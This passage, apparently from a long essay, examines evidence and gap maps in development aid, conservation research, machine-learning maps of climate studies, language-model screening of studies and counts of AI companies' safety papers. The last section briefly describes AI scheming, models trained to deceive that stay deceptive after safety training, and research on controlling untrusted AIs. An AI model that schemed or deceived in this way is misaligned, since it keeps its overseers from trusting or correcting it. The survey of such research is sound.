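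The best example in White's paper is Porticus, the foundation that commissioned a map on the abuse of children in institutions. Porticus and its advisers compared its existing grants with the map and found that some of the money was going to kinds of work with little research behind them, mainly safeguarding. They also found that most of the studies came from rich countries, while Porticus works mostly in poorer ones. The foundation then commissioned an evaluation, in African countries, of a programme whose evidence all came from the United States. That evaluation closely matches a gap in the map, though the staff may already have known that the research was American.

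Other funders have made maps part of their procedures. IMMANA, a research programme on agriculture and nutrition, required grant applicants to justify their proposed studies by referring to its map. This guarantees that applicants look at the map, but White gives no example of a proposal that changed or failed because of it. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, commissioned a map of research on violence against children after a broader map showed a lack of reviews on the subject.

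White's table lists nine maps, four of which he counts as having informed decisions about which new studies to fund. He was then Campbell's chief executive, CEDIL's research director and one of the disability map's authors, and some of his information came from people at the organisations that had ordered the maps. In every case, the funder had planned a use for the map before ordering it, so the paper can't show how often maps go unused. The evidence from 3ie is also self-reported, since 3ie made the map of agricultural risk, funded the 14 crop insurance studies that followed, and reported the connection between them.

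More recent work doesn't settle the question. Fredlund and colleagues studied how teams make maps, but not whether funders act on them. Virendrakumar and colleagues write that maps "have been demonstrated to be valuable tools for decision-making", but they cite other publications for this claim, and their own study will measure the accuracy of software. As of 2026, there seems to be no published evaluation that compares funders' choices with and without a map.

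A funder could run this comparison without much difficulty by asking a panel to rank a list of research questions before and after seeing the map. If the ranking hardly changed, the panel would have gained little from the map beyond reassurance about its first ranking.

### Choosing between the gaps

The map shows very few studies that measured whether people with disabilities get vaccinated or whether they can vote. If DFID had been able to pay for only one new evaluation, the map would not have helped it choose between these two questions. The decision would have fallen to the kind of panel that maps were supposed to improve on. This is a serious objection to using maps to set priorities.

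White and colleagues tell mapmakers to include unfinished studies because one main purpose of a map is to be the basis for a consultation on what to research next. The case for maps is that a panel argues better when its members start from the same facts. Members can still disagree about whether stigma matters more than jobs, but they don't have to guess how much research there is on stigma. If a psychiatrist on the panel says that mental health is neglected, the others can point to 93 studies. The psychiatrist might answer that most of the evaluations are poor, and the panel would then be discussing the quality of the research, which is more useful than arguing about how much of it exists.

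This seems right, but panel members who rely on the same facts will also share any mistakes in them. When members work from memory, some overestimate the research on a topic and others underestimate it, and averaging their answers cancels some of the error. If they have all read in the same summary that most studies concern physical impairments, they will all be wrong in the same direction. The 44 reviews in the fullest cell could mislead a whole panel in the same way. A panel that relies on a map should also look at some of the studies themselves.

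Mapmakers can also show a panel more than counts of studies. In *Advancing interactive evidence maps*, Burchett, Stansfield and colleagues (2024) put 18 reviews of digital programmes for drug and alcohol problems beside 40 such programmes that were in use, or available, in England. A panel can use a map like that to look for services that people already receive but nobody has reviewed to see whether they work. Those gaps are probably more urgent than empty cells for services that no one offers.

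## Systematic maps in environmental science: conservation and human well-being

The disability map held only evaluations and reviews, and its team appraised both. Environmental scientists, by contrast, usually include many kinds of research in their systematic maps and often appraise none of it. One of the largest covers how nature conservation affects people in poorer countries. It contains more than a thousand articles, but fewer than a tenth can support a claim about cause and effect.

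### How a systematic map differs from 3ie's maps

*A methodology for systematic mapping in environmental sciences* (James, Randall and Haddaway, 2016) gave the field its first step-by-step procedure, adapted from the Social Care Institute for Excellence. This British body had started mapping partly because it lacked the data to answer its questions with systematic reviews. The steps from protocol to coding are much like 3ie's.

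A map can start from a looser question than a review can. Reviewers usually need a question that names the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome, which James and colleagues call a closed-framed question. One of their examples is whether deflectors on planting machines reduce the pesticide dust that reaches nearby plants. An open-framed question does not specify some of these elements. Researchers have asked, for example, what "integrated landscape approaches" are and how effectively people have used them in the tropics.

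This freedom makes gaps harder to find. Part of the aim of a question like that is to learn what the approaches are, so nobody can list all the rows in advance. But if the rows come from the studies, the map can't show an approach that nobody has studied.

Mapmakers in this field also accept more kinds of study than 3ie does. James and colleagues allow experiments, surveys, qualitative research, economic analyses and even theoretical papers, because a systematic map doesn't combine the results. 3ie's water team had to leave out the study in which women in Gujarat described their back problems. A systematic map could have included it and coded it as qualitative.

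The main product of a systematic map is a database, often a spreadsheet, with a row for each study and columns for details such as country, species, intervention, design and length. James and colleagues strongly recommend making it searchable, so that readers can draw their own grids and charts. A funder who finds the published grid too coarse can then sort the studies again by country or method. The gaps readers find therefore depend less on the team's framework, but readers still can't sort by anything the team didn't record, such as whether the programmes in the disability map tried to change people or their surroundings.

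James and colleagues make critical appraisal optional. One reason is that it's hard to judge how far a study's findings apply elsewhere without a specific question, and broad maps often don't have one. But they think appraisal may be particularly useful when a map includes many study designs, as these maps often do.

The Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which sets standards for this work, issued the current version of its guidelines in 2022 and was still updating parts of them in December 2025. Its *Aims and Scope* includes critical appraisal in the definition of reviews but not of maps. The Collaboration for Environmental Evidence (2023) also publishes a checklist, last revised in August 2025, that rates each step of a map or similar overview gold, green, amber or red but omits critical appraisal. A map can therefore earn gold for its search, screening and coding even if nobody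 has judged whether the studies in it are sound.

### Making the conservation map

Conservation organisations increasingly claim that protecting nature also helps the people who live nearby. Their critics point to families evicted from parks, lost access to land and conflicts with wild animals. Both sides have often relied on anecdotes. McKinnon, Cheng and colleagues (2016) catalogued the research on this dispute in *What are the effects of nature conservation on human well-being?* The charity Conservation International led the work, with money from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation.

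Between November 2014 and April 2015, the team searched 11 academic databases, two search engines and the websites of 30 organisations. It had tested its search terms on 20 articles it already knew to be relevant. It also emailed 50 specialists to ask for documents and other places to look. The team searched only in English and had trouble getting books and regional journals such as the *Indian Forester*.

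An article had to meet four conditions:

- It dealt with identifiable people, communities or nations outside the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries.
- It concerned a specific programme or policy to protect or manage nature on site. Zoos, seed banks and air quality rules didn't count, and neither did people's everyday use of a forest.
- It measured or observed some effect on human well-being.
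- It reported empirical research, not a model or a commentary.

The team's question also called for a comparison between places or groups, or over time, but almost a quarter of the included articles made none.

Two researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, and the final map included 1,043 articles. Because that was too many for two people to code each one, the team compared two coders' work on ten articles, then used one coder per article and met regularly to discuss doubtful cases. By contrast, James and colleagues cite a social care standard under which at least two people code every record. The mapping team also counted articles, not studies, so a project that produced three papers would appear three times.

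The grid has eight columns for conservation actions: protecting areas, managing land and water, managing resources such as fish and timber, managing species, education, law and policy, economic incentives, and building up local institutions. Its ten rows are parts of well-being: income and work, material living standards, health, education, social relations, safety, governance, satisfaction with life, culture and spirituality, and freedom of choice. The team took the actions from a standard classification that conservation bodies already used. For well-being, it had to choose among several competing classifications. Experts at a workshop refined the categories after the first round of screening.

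That makes 80 cells, compared with 816 in the disability map. Cells this broad fill up easily. A strict reserve that keeps farmers out and a safari park that employs them would both count as area protection, and studies of their effects on income would go in the same cell.

### Where the articles are

McKinnon and colleagues report these totals, in which an article can count more than once:

| Articles in the map | Number |
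|---|---|
| All articles | 1,043 |
| Measured economic well-being | over 700 |
| Measured material living standards | over 400 |
| Measured governance and empowerment | over 400 |
| Took place in forests | 733 |
| Took place in marine areas | 131 |
| Took place in rivers, lakes and other fresh water | 44 |
| Impact evaluations | 67 |

The cell for resource management and economic well-being contains the most articles. Many articles also cover the economic effects of area protection, land and water management, and economic incentives. The map has little on education programmes or building institutions. Researchers have rarely studied safety or culture as outcomes, and have studied freedom of choice even less. According to the paper's abstract, fewer than 2% of the articles measured health.

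McKinnon and colleagues suspect that researchers often measure what is easy to measure. Large household surveys already contain figures on income and possessions, while a study of cultural change usually has to collect its own data and may need longer than the programme lasts. Health studies, such as one on whether a fishing ban affects child nutrition, also require knowledge of epidemiology, which conservation scientists usually lack. The team is surprised that health is so neglected, since conservation groups promote the value of wild food.

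It recommends reviewing the evidence where there are many articles, and running impact evaluations where there are a moderate number or where most of the studies are weak. Where there are no articles, it recommends first asking whether the action could plausibly affect the outcome, and testing the action only if it could.

### A full cell with little causal evidence

Governments often put national parks on remote land that few people wanted to farm, so the villages near a park may be poor for reasons unrelated to the park. A survey that finds poverty beside a park can't show whether the park caused the poverty, reduced it or made no difference. Finding out requires an impact evaluation, which might compare the villages near the park with similar villages elsewhere.

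Few of the articles in the map are impact evaluations. The results section reports that 9% used quantitative methods to examine causal effects, but counts only 67 impact evaluations (6.4%). Most of these used quasi-experimental designs, in which researchers look for a fair comparison without assigning the programme at random. The paper gives the share of true experiments as 0.04%, which must be a misprint because it would be less than one article. The shares for the other designs leave about 5%, or a handful of articles.

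More than a quarter of all the articles, at least 261, concern the economic effects of protected areas, but most of these are not impact evaluations. Even if all 67 impact evaluations were in this cell, nearly three quarters of its articles would be other kinds of study. A proportional share would be about 17. The true number is probably somewhere in between, because the impact evaluations cluster on economic and material outcomes. A funder who saw only the number of articles would probably conclude, mistakenly, that researchers had settled the question or at least studied it thoroughly.

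The article count for governance is even more misleading. More than 400 articles measured governance or empowerment, but McKinnon and colleagues found few robust evaluations among them. Health has far fewer articles, but a larger share of them are impact evaluations than in many of the well-studied cells. Comparing the two rows by article count would therefore overstate how much more researchers know about governance than about health.

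The same thing happens with countries. India and Nepal are among the five countries with the most articles, but the five with the most impact evaluations are China, Costa Rica, Brazil, Thailand and Tanzania. McKinnon and colleagues attribute this partly to political support and good long-term data in the countries where evaluators have worked.

The figure of 67 is open to dispute. Pullin and colleagues reviewed the effects of protected areas worldwide in 2013 and appraised 79 impact evaluations. The map includes 56 of the studies in their review. If McKinnon's team had classed all 56 as impact evaluations, only 11 of the 67 would cover other kinds of conservation. More likely, the two teams used different criteria for what counts as an impact evaluation. Some of the classifications are probably also wrong, because most articles had only one coder.

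Still, the existing reviews suggest that the shortage is real. Pullin and colleagues could not say how much protected areas help or harm people. Bowler and colleagues reviewed 42 evaluations of community forest management and could not tell whether it improved livelihoods. Samii and colleagues reviewed a related policy, transferring control of forests to local bodies, and found three quantitative articles on its effects on people. One reported a rise of up to 35% in spending per person in Ethiopia. In a second review, of payments to landowners and communities for looking after nature, they found two articles on poverty, which estimated income gains of 4% in Mozambique and 14% in China. The map has 733 articles on forests, but these two reviews, which looked for causal estimates for two prominent forest policies, found only five articles on how the policies affect people.

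This complicates the usual advice to treat a full cell without a good review as a synthesis gap. McKinnon and colleagues name the effect of protected areas on governance as a priority for review, and think there are enough rigorous evaluations to make one worthwhile. They may be right, but the number of articles in the cell is not evidence of that. Their paper includes a second grid that shows only impact evaluations, and a funder should check it before paying for a review of what works.

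Under 3ie's usual rules, the map would have shrunk to roughly the 67 impact evaluations and the eight systematic reviews that the team found and appraised separately. Its grid would have been easier to read correctly, because a full cell would have meant many causal studies. 3ie labels the map "All study designs" in its catalogue, so readers can see that the counts include other kinds of study.

The stricter rule would also have excluded useful research. If a government evicts a village to create a park, researchers don't need a control group to establish that the villagers lost their homes. Interviews may be the best way to learn what a sacred forest means to the people who use it. McKinnon and colleagues say their design categories describe the articles and don't rank their quality. They also think interviews may suit outcomes such as culture and freedom better than the usual quantitative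 designs. The environmental approach keeps this work, provided that the database records each study's design and readers use that information.

### Lists of questions from experts

Conservation scientists also set priorities by expert opinion. William Sutherland, a British ecologist, has organised a series of exercises in which specialists agree on the most important unanswered questions in a field. *One hundred questions of importance to the conservation of global biological diversity* (2009) started with 2,291 questions from 761 people. Academics and representatives of conservation organisations shortened the list by email vote, then chose the final hundred at a two-day workshop. McKinnon's map, by contrast, took almost two and a half years from its first workshop to publication.

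A list like this can include questions that don't fit in a grid of actions and outcomes. One of the hundred questions is whether ecosystems have thresholds, points at which the loss of species disrupts how the ecosystem functions, and how scientists could predict them. That question isn't about any programme, so it would have no cell in McKinnon's map however many studies addressed it. The participants also judged how much each answer would matter to conservation. McKinnon and colleagues concede that the links in their map are not equally important, and they leave the task of working out which ones most need better evidence as a next step.

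The specialists can't supply an inventory of studies. They may know that the research on governance is weak, but a funder can't learn from their votes that hundreds of articles exist, which ones they are or how many have a comparison group. A panel would also be unlikely to notice that the countries with the most studies differ from those with the most evaluations. Researchers may already have answered a question on the list in work the participants hadn't read.

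Jucker, Wintle and colleagues (2018) came close to testing the lists in this way in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*. They used a questionnaire to ask people how relevant each of Sutherland's hundred questions was, and counted the review articles published on each as a measure of research effort. Three themes stood out among the questions that scored high on relevance but had few reviews: freshwater ecosystems, the role of social structures in how people treat the environment, and the impact of conservation programmes.

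Two of these match gaps in McKinnon's map, which has only 44 articles on fresh water and few sound evaluations of impact. This agreement is encouraging but rough, because the map covers effects on people in poorer countries, while the hundred questions cover conservation everywhere. Jucker and colleagues also counted reviews rather than primary studies, and a topic with few reviews may still have plenty of research.

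Their study shows how a count can complement expert judgement. The specialists supplied the questions and the ratings, and the count showed where researchers had done little since. It couldn't reveal anything the specialists had left out, because it started from their list. To find omissions, someone would have to start from the gaps in a map and check whether any of the hundred questions covered them. Health would be a good gap to check first. Conservation scientists may seldom study it because they aren't epidemiologists, and a panel of them might fail to ask about it for the same reason.

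## A map made with machine learning: studies of climate impacts

McKinnon's team could not assign two coders to each of its 1,043 articles. The research on how climate change is already affecting the world is about a hundred times larger than that set. The number of relevant studies per year has grown more than a hundredfold since 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published its first report. The climate researcher Max Callaghan said in AFP's *Climate change may already impact majority* (2021) that the scientists who wrote that report could read the whole field, but doing so now would take "millions of authors".

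Callaghan, Schleussner and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to do most of the sorting for *Machine learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies*. They read fewer than 2,500 abstracts themselves and estimated that about 100,000 publications deal with observed effects of climate. They then compared how much research covered each part of the world with whether the climate there had changed.

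### Training a classifier on a sample

The team searched two large databases and found about 600,000 records. It tested the search terms by checking that they returned the relevant studies from the tables of observed impacts in the IPCC's previous assessment.

Team members then read 2,373 abstracts and marked 1,125 as relevant. They included any study of how climate had affected people or nature, even if it did not mention human influence on the climate. One such study looked at how deaths from heart disease in the Chinese province of Hubei vary with temperature. They excluded predictions of future impacts. For each relevant study, they coded what was affected, such as ecosystems or coasts, and which climate variable was responsible.

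At first, several people coded the same abstracts and discussed their differences. Later, each abstract had one coder. The team measured agreement in the first stage with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The groups' averages ranged from 0.66 to 1.

Relevant records were a minority, so the team used an early version of the classifier, along with keyword searches, to pick abstracts that were likely to be relevant. This gave the classifier more relevant examples to learn from but made the sample unrepresentative, so the team also read 732 records drawn at random and tested the classifier's decisions about relevance only on those.

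The classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model that had already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. The team trained it further on the labelled abstracts to predict whether a person would include a record. To test it, they held back a fifth of the random records, trained the model on all the other labelled records, and compared its predictions for the held-back fifth with the human labels. They repeated this with each of the other fifths.

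A test like this gives two main figures. Recall is the share of relevant studies that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of the studies it selects that are relevant. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier's average F1 score for relevance was 0.71, the score it would get if it found 71% of the relevant studies and 71% of its selections were relevant. Its scores were higher for identifying what was affected (0.84) and which climate variable was responsible (0.79).

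To estimate the uncertainty, the team trained five versions of the model on different parts of the labelled data and measured how much their predictions varied. They estimated that there were 102,160 relevant studies, with a range from 64,386 to 164,274 (the paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures). This range doesn't account for studies that the search missed. It also doesn't account for mistakes that the human coders had in common, because all five versions were trained on the same coders' labels.

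### Setting the research against changes in the climate

The conservation map had only 44 articles on fresh water, but the map couldn't show whether 44 was too few. Callaghan and colleagues had a way to judge this for climate research, because weather records show where the climate has changed, whether or not anyone has studied the effects.

The team first used software to find place names in the titles and abstracts. They then divided the world into squares 2.5 degrees wide, about 280 kilometres at the equator, and split each study equally among the squares covered by the smallest place it named. Sudan covers 27 squares, so 11 studies of Sudan as a whole add 11/27, or about 0.4 of a study, to each square. Four studies of Khartoum add four to the square that contains the city. The team counted a square with fewer than five studies as having little evidence.

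They then compared trends in temperature and rainfall records since 1951 with simulations from ten climate models, each run both with and without human influence. They attributed a trend at least partly to people if natural causes alone were unlikely to produce it and it was at least as strong as in the simulations with human influence. They found such trends across 80% of the world's land outside Antarctica, where 85% of people live.

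Finally, they laid one map over the other. A third of the land had an attributed trend but little research. Only 11% of the world's people live there, partly because these areas include much of Siberia and the Sahara. But the difference between rich and poor countries is large:

| Where people live | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed trend, 5 or more studies per square | 88% | 50% |
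| Attributed trend, 20 or more studies per square (included in the row above) | 81% | 17% |
| Attributed trend, fewer than 5 studies per square | 3% | 23% |
| No attributed trend (the remainder) | 9% | 27% |

Callaghan and colleagues call this an "attribution gap" and conclude that low-income countries need more research on climate impacts. Their conclusion has better support than one based only on an empty cell, because a place where the climate has measurably changed probably has impacts to study.

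The last row of the table shows a weakness in the method. In parts of central Africa, the team could not attribute a trend because weather records were too few, natural variation was too large or the models were not good enough. These places also have few studies of impacts. A funder who looked only for squares with a proven trend and little research would therefore miss some of the least studied places in the world.

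A change in the climate is also only a rough measure of need. It doesn't show how many people in a square depend on rain to grow their food, or whether they could cope with a drought. The team couldn't check whether the trend described in each study matched the trend in its square. This matters most for rainfall, because it has increased in some places and decreased in others. Only 8% of the hand-coded studies explicitly linked an effect to climate change, so a square with 20 studies may have little direct evidence of what climate change has done there.

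The counting method may also exaggerate the gap. A national study adds less to each square in a large country than in a small one, which makes large countries look less studied. The search terms were in English, so the search may have missed research on West Africa written in French. These problems could explain part of the difference between 81% and 17%, but probably not most of it.

Nobody appraised the studies, and Callaghan and colleagues write that their map is no substitute for careful assessment by experts. They hope it will help reviewers choose which topics and regions to examine.

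### Choosing what to compare the research with

A later map, *Machine learning map of climate policy literature* (Callaghan, Banisch and colleagues, 2025), classified 84,990 papers on policies to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. It compared the number of papers on each country with two measures of need, the country's emissions and the number of climate policies it had enacted, using a list of 7,551 policies worldwide. The two measures gave different results.

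The map has 11,716 studies of the United Kingdom per billion tonnes of the country's annual greenhouse gas emissions, compared with 1,337 for the United States and 158 for China. By this measure, researchers have badly neglected China. But China has many studies for each policy it has enacted, while African countries have very few. A funder who wanted to find ways to cut the most emissions might therefore choose China, while one who wanted to learn whether existing policies work might choose Africa. Measuring need still depends on human judgement about which comparison matters.

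In some fields, it isn't clear that research should match any outside measure. *Scientific literature on carbon dioxide removal revealed as much larger* (Lück, Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) maps 28,976 studies of ways to take carbon dioxide out of the air. More than half are about biochar, a kind of charcoal added to soil. Planting trees accounts for 99.9% of the carbon dioxide that such methods now remove, but only 12% of the studies. Machines that capture it directly from the air attract 75% of announced investment and account for 2.8% of the studies.

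Lück and colleagues say that these shares need not match, because the technologies are at different stages. People have planted trees for centuries, and a well-understood method may need less research than a new one. But they ask for more studies of direct air capture in particular places, because its success depends on local geology, energy prices and public acceptance.

### Using large language models to screen studies

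A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can apply written criteria without the thousands of labelled abstracts that DistilBERT needed. In *Testing the utility of GPT for title and abstract screening*, Nykvist, Macura and colleagues (2025) gave three OpenAI models from 2023 the eligibility criteria for a review of electric vehicle charging stations. The models scored 11,984 records from 0 to 1 for likely relevance, and the team compared the scores with decisions people had already made.

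The best of the three, a version of GPT-4, gave these results, depending on the score a record needed to stay in:

| Minimum score | Relevant records kept | Irrelevant records removed | Share of kept records that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 55% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 62% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 79% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 97% | 17% |

With a cutoff of 0.8, the model would have saved people three quarters of the screening and missed 4% of the relevant studies. With a cutoff of 0.9, it would have missed half of them. The team knew this only because people had already screened every record. A team starting a new map doesn't have those screening results, and Nykvist and colleagues say researchers still need a sound way to choose the cutoff in advance.

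The last column shows that even at 0.8, 19 out of 20 of the records the model kept were irrelevant. That is acceptable if people then read them, but a map that counted them all would show about twenty times as many studies as it should.

Tests on other reviews show that the results depend on the model. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026) compared three models on five medical reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies in each review when they screened titles and abstracts. Qwen 2.5 saved the most work but found only 77% to 89%. Language models are much worse at searching for studies than at screening them. In a systematic review of 19 tests, Clark (2025) found that searches by generative AI missed a median of 91% of the relevant studies, so mapmakers still need to search databases.

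It isn't clear whether large language models are better than classifiers trained on human labels. A scoping review of 222 articles by Harasgama and colleagues (2026) found no study that compared the two.

### Using them to code studies

A single model extracts information from studies with about 80% accuracy overall, and 72% in social science, according to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (2026). Models are good at recognising interventions and locations but worse at outcomes and study designs. This is a problem for evidence and gap maps, which depend on both outcomes and study designs. Accuracy rose to 94% where two different models gave the same answer.

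Human coders disagree too, so a difference between a model and a person isn't always the model's mistake. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a map of software engineering research, two people sorted 88 papers into 22 categories and agreed on 65.9% of them. The model agreed with the human coders on 67.0% to 81.8%. About a third of the papers would move to another row if a different person coded them. Replacing the second person with a model would probably not increase disagreement much, but it might hide how vague the categories are.

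More recent models seem to make fewer mistakes, though the evidence is hard to interpret. For *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve computer code written by language models, two Claude models screened the studies and one of them extracted the data. The author then checked their work, overturned 11 of 644 decisions to include a study, and corrected 4 of 920 rows of data. These very low rates may understate the models' mistakes, because the author had seen the models' answers, and people may accept a plausible answer that they would not have given themselves. For a better test, the author had an engineer recode random samples without seeing the model's decisions.

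### Which errors grow as people check less

If people check only the studies that a model keeps, they can remove the ones that don't belong but won't see the ones it wrongly excluded. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), an evidence map of software that analyses students' comments on their teachers, used two models to screen records. Apart from a test sample, nobody reviewed the records that both models excluded. The human check was also weak, since two people who judged the same 51 records agreed on 36, a kappa of only 0.11.

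A team can also set a standard that allows too many missed studies. In *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review*, Rubinstein, Grant and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 screen 43,480 articles on American opioid policy, and it recommended excluding 41,742. The team would accept a false exclusion rate of 10%, meaning that up to 10% of the excluded articles should have been included. But 10% of 41,742 is more than 4,000 articles, over twice as many as GPT-4 kept, so screening could meet this standard and still miss most of the relevant research. Recall, the share of relevant articles that screening keeps, would be a safer measure, though estimating it requires people to read a large random sample of the excluded records.

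**Mistakes in rare categories.** A classifier learns a category from studies that people have labelled, so it does worst on categories with few labelled examples. In the climate policy map, the F1 score was 0.86 for economic policies such as carbon taxes (460 labelled papers). It fell to 0.31 for policies that provide information or training (57 papers) and to 0 for policies that create or change institutions (44 papers).

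The team did not publish a count for institutions, because that category could have looked like a gap in the research when the classifier simply had too few training examples. It reported mainly on broad categories and on the few narrow ones that the classifier recognised well. This makes the counts more reliable, but it can also hide small gaps, as the broad education category did in the disability map.

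The same weakness can fill a cell that should be empty. If a classifier wrongly put one in a thousand of 100,000 papers in the same cell, a topic that nobody had studied would appear to have 100 papers. Lück and colleagues name agroforestry as a relatively neglected method of removing carbon dioxide, but say their classifiers were much worse at recognising it than at recognising biochar. A funder should have someone read the papers in and around a cell like that before treating it as a gap, which need not take long because there are few of them.

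A model may make the same mistake every time, whereas a tired human coder makes mistakes more or less at random. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that accuracy drops sharply for texts that aren't in English, which would make some countries look less studied than they are. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* (2025) warns that models may favour randomised trials over observational studies if trials were more common in the text they learned from. A map with that bias would show too little of the interview-based research that environmental scientists deliberately include.

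A second model may miss such errors, because it may have learned from much the same text. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 348 studies, had models annotate each study once, with no second coding by people. Its agreement figures compare one model-assisted coding with another, so they show that the coding was consistent but not that it was correct.

Errors build up in the climate map because a study is placed correctly only if the classifier gets its relevance, subject and climate variable right and the software identifies the right location. The uncertainty therefore grows as the cells get smaller. For example, there are an estimated 268 studies of mountains, snow and ice in Africa that involve an attributed trend, with a range from 143 to 514.

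Once a team has trained a classifier, it can add new studies with little extra work, so both of Callaghan's teams call their maps "living". Jan Minx, who worked on both, says in the Potsdam Institute's *A wealth of evidence* that the policy map is the basis for a planned evidence bank that would update itself as new studies appear. Someone still has to run the updates, though. Lück and colleagues last searched for studies in May 2023, and their map came out in July 2025.

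A classifier trained on old abstracts may also get worse as a field changes, because it may not recognise new methods or the new words for them. The newest topics would then appear to have fewer studies than they do. The original test scores would not reveal the problem, because they come from old abstracts too. People would have to keep labelling random samples of new records to notice it.

In Sightsavers' planned test, Virendrakumar and colleagues will have people and software separately update the same map of cataract research, and then compare the results.

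## Two maps of safety research at AI companies

Callaghan's team could map climate research from two databases because academics publish most of what they find. Companies do much of the research on AI safety, and they have less reason to publish it. Two teams have counted the papers that companies do publish, to see which topics the companies neglect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found almost no papers on several kinds of research meant for more advanced AI systems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found little research on the AI products that people already use in fields such as medicine and finance.

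Both teams sorted papers by topic and institution. Neither produced a full evidence and gap map, because they didn't include columns for outcomes or appraise the papers. Without outcome columns, a reader can't see which methods researchers have tested against which dangers.

### Eleven areas of research

Delaney and colleagues wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They wanted to help governments and charities avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They covered papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents.

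They chose their categories by reading research agendas and earlier classifications and by consulting experts. Because the list came from the wider field, it could include areas where the companies had published nothing. The table gives the counts from the report's first version and a corrected one. "Misaligned" describes an AI system that is inclined to act in ways its developer doesn't intend.

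| Research area | What researchers try to do | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train systems on people's judgements, even where people find the answers hard to judge | 21 | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what the numbers inside a model represent and how it reasons | 17 | 19 |
| Robustness | Make systems behave acceptably on unusual or hostile inputs | 8 | 10 |
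| Safety evaluations | Test whether a system has dangerous abilities or tendencies | 7 | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Find out whether systems try to gain resources or influence, and discourage it | 3 | 3 |
| Honest AI | Get systems to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 2 | 3 |
| Safety by design | Develop new kinds of AI that are safer from the start, for example with mathematical proofs | 2 | 2 |
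| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model | 0 | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple misaligned systems on purpose, to study them and test remedies | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Keep systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned | 0 | 0 |
| All papers | | 61 | 80 |

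The first four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. The largest, enhancing human feedback, has 31 papers and covers methods at very different stages of development. Companies already train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give answers that human raters prefer. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, is still speculative. It is one proposal for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't fully understand. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that would be useful soon, so few of the 31 papers may be about debate.

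Some safety evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a biological weapon. Others test how a system tends to behave, including whether it might be acting harmlessly in tests so that it can act differently later (scheming).

The term "model organisms" comes from biology, where researchers study mice in place of people. In a 2024 model-organism experiment, researchers trained models to be deceptive and found that the models generally stayed deceptive after safety training. For multi-agent safety, Delaney and colleagues give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs interacted in ways nobody intended and the stock market briefly lost about a trillion dollars.

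### What the search missed

The team looked through the three companies' websites for links to papers. It also wrote a program to search a preprint server, where researchers post papers before a journal accepts them. The program looked for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author who worked at one of the companies. The team then read the titles and abstracts and put each paper in the one category that fitted best, using a language model as a check.

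On 25 September 2024, IAPS replaced the report because a coding issue had left out some relevant papers. The corrected version includes 19 more papers, ten of them on human feedback. The number of papers on unlearning rose from zero to two, so the first version had shown a gap that didn't exist.

The corrected count is also incomplete. In the discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* on the forum LessWrong, a reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work estimated that the data missed about half of it. The team replied that most of the missing papers had no search term in their titles and no link on the company's website. It decided not to add them because adding papers for only one company would make the comparison unfair, which is defensible but leaves the count too low.

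The team also let each company decide what counted as a paper. It included "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic called it a paper on its website, although Google DeepMind may use the word more strictly. In the first version, Anthropic had 12 of the 17 interpretability papers. Some of that lead may be due to how the companies labeled their work and to the missing papers.

Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their count of zero for multi-agent safety is too low. Google DeepMind has a Game Theory and Multi-Agent team and had developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for whether AI agents cooperate. The search missed this work because some papers had a first author from another institution, some had no link on the company's website, and a title such as "Melting Pot 2.0" contains none of the search terms.

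Even an accurate count of zero would mean only that the companies had published nothing on a topic, and much safety research happens elsewhere. One LessWrong reader guessed that outside researchers had written more than 90 papers on unlearning. Nobody in the discussion had counted them, and a funder would need to count them before treating unlearning as neglected. The companies had published two papers on safety by design, while a British government research agency had committed £59 million to one version of it.

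### Guessing at unpublished research

A company may have done the research but not published it. Researchers in other fields leave studies unpublished too, but companies have particular reasons for secrecy. A method that makes a system safer may also make it more useful, so publishing it could help competitors. Governments may worry about what foreign rivals would learn. Research also sometimes goes unpublished because nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper.

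These reasons apply to some topics more than others, so secrecy distorts comparisons between topics. Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies hold back a lot of robustness research, because describing a defence can help an attacker get round it. They think interpretability is relatively safe to publish. The map has 19 papers on interpretability and 10 on robustness, but the companies could be doing as much work on robustness as on interpretability.

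Delaney and colleagues couldn't count unpublished papers, so they considered how much each kind of research would help each company improve its reputation, deal with regulation, and make its products more useful. If a company has published little research of a kind that would help it a lot, it may have unpublished work or may start some soon. The gap is more likely to be real if the research wouldn't help the company much.

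They named three areas where they expected few papers and little change in the companies' incentives:

- **Model organisms of misalignment.** News that a company had built a deceptive AI system could alarm the public and encourage regulation. It could also make the company easier to sue, because it would have known about the danger.
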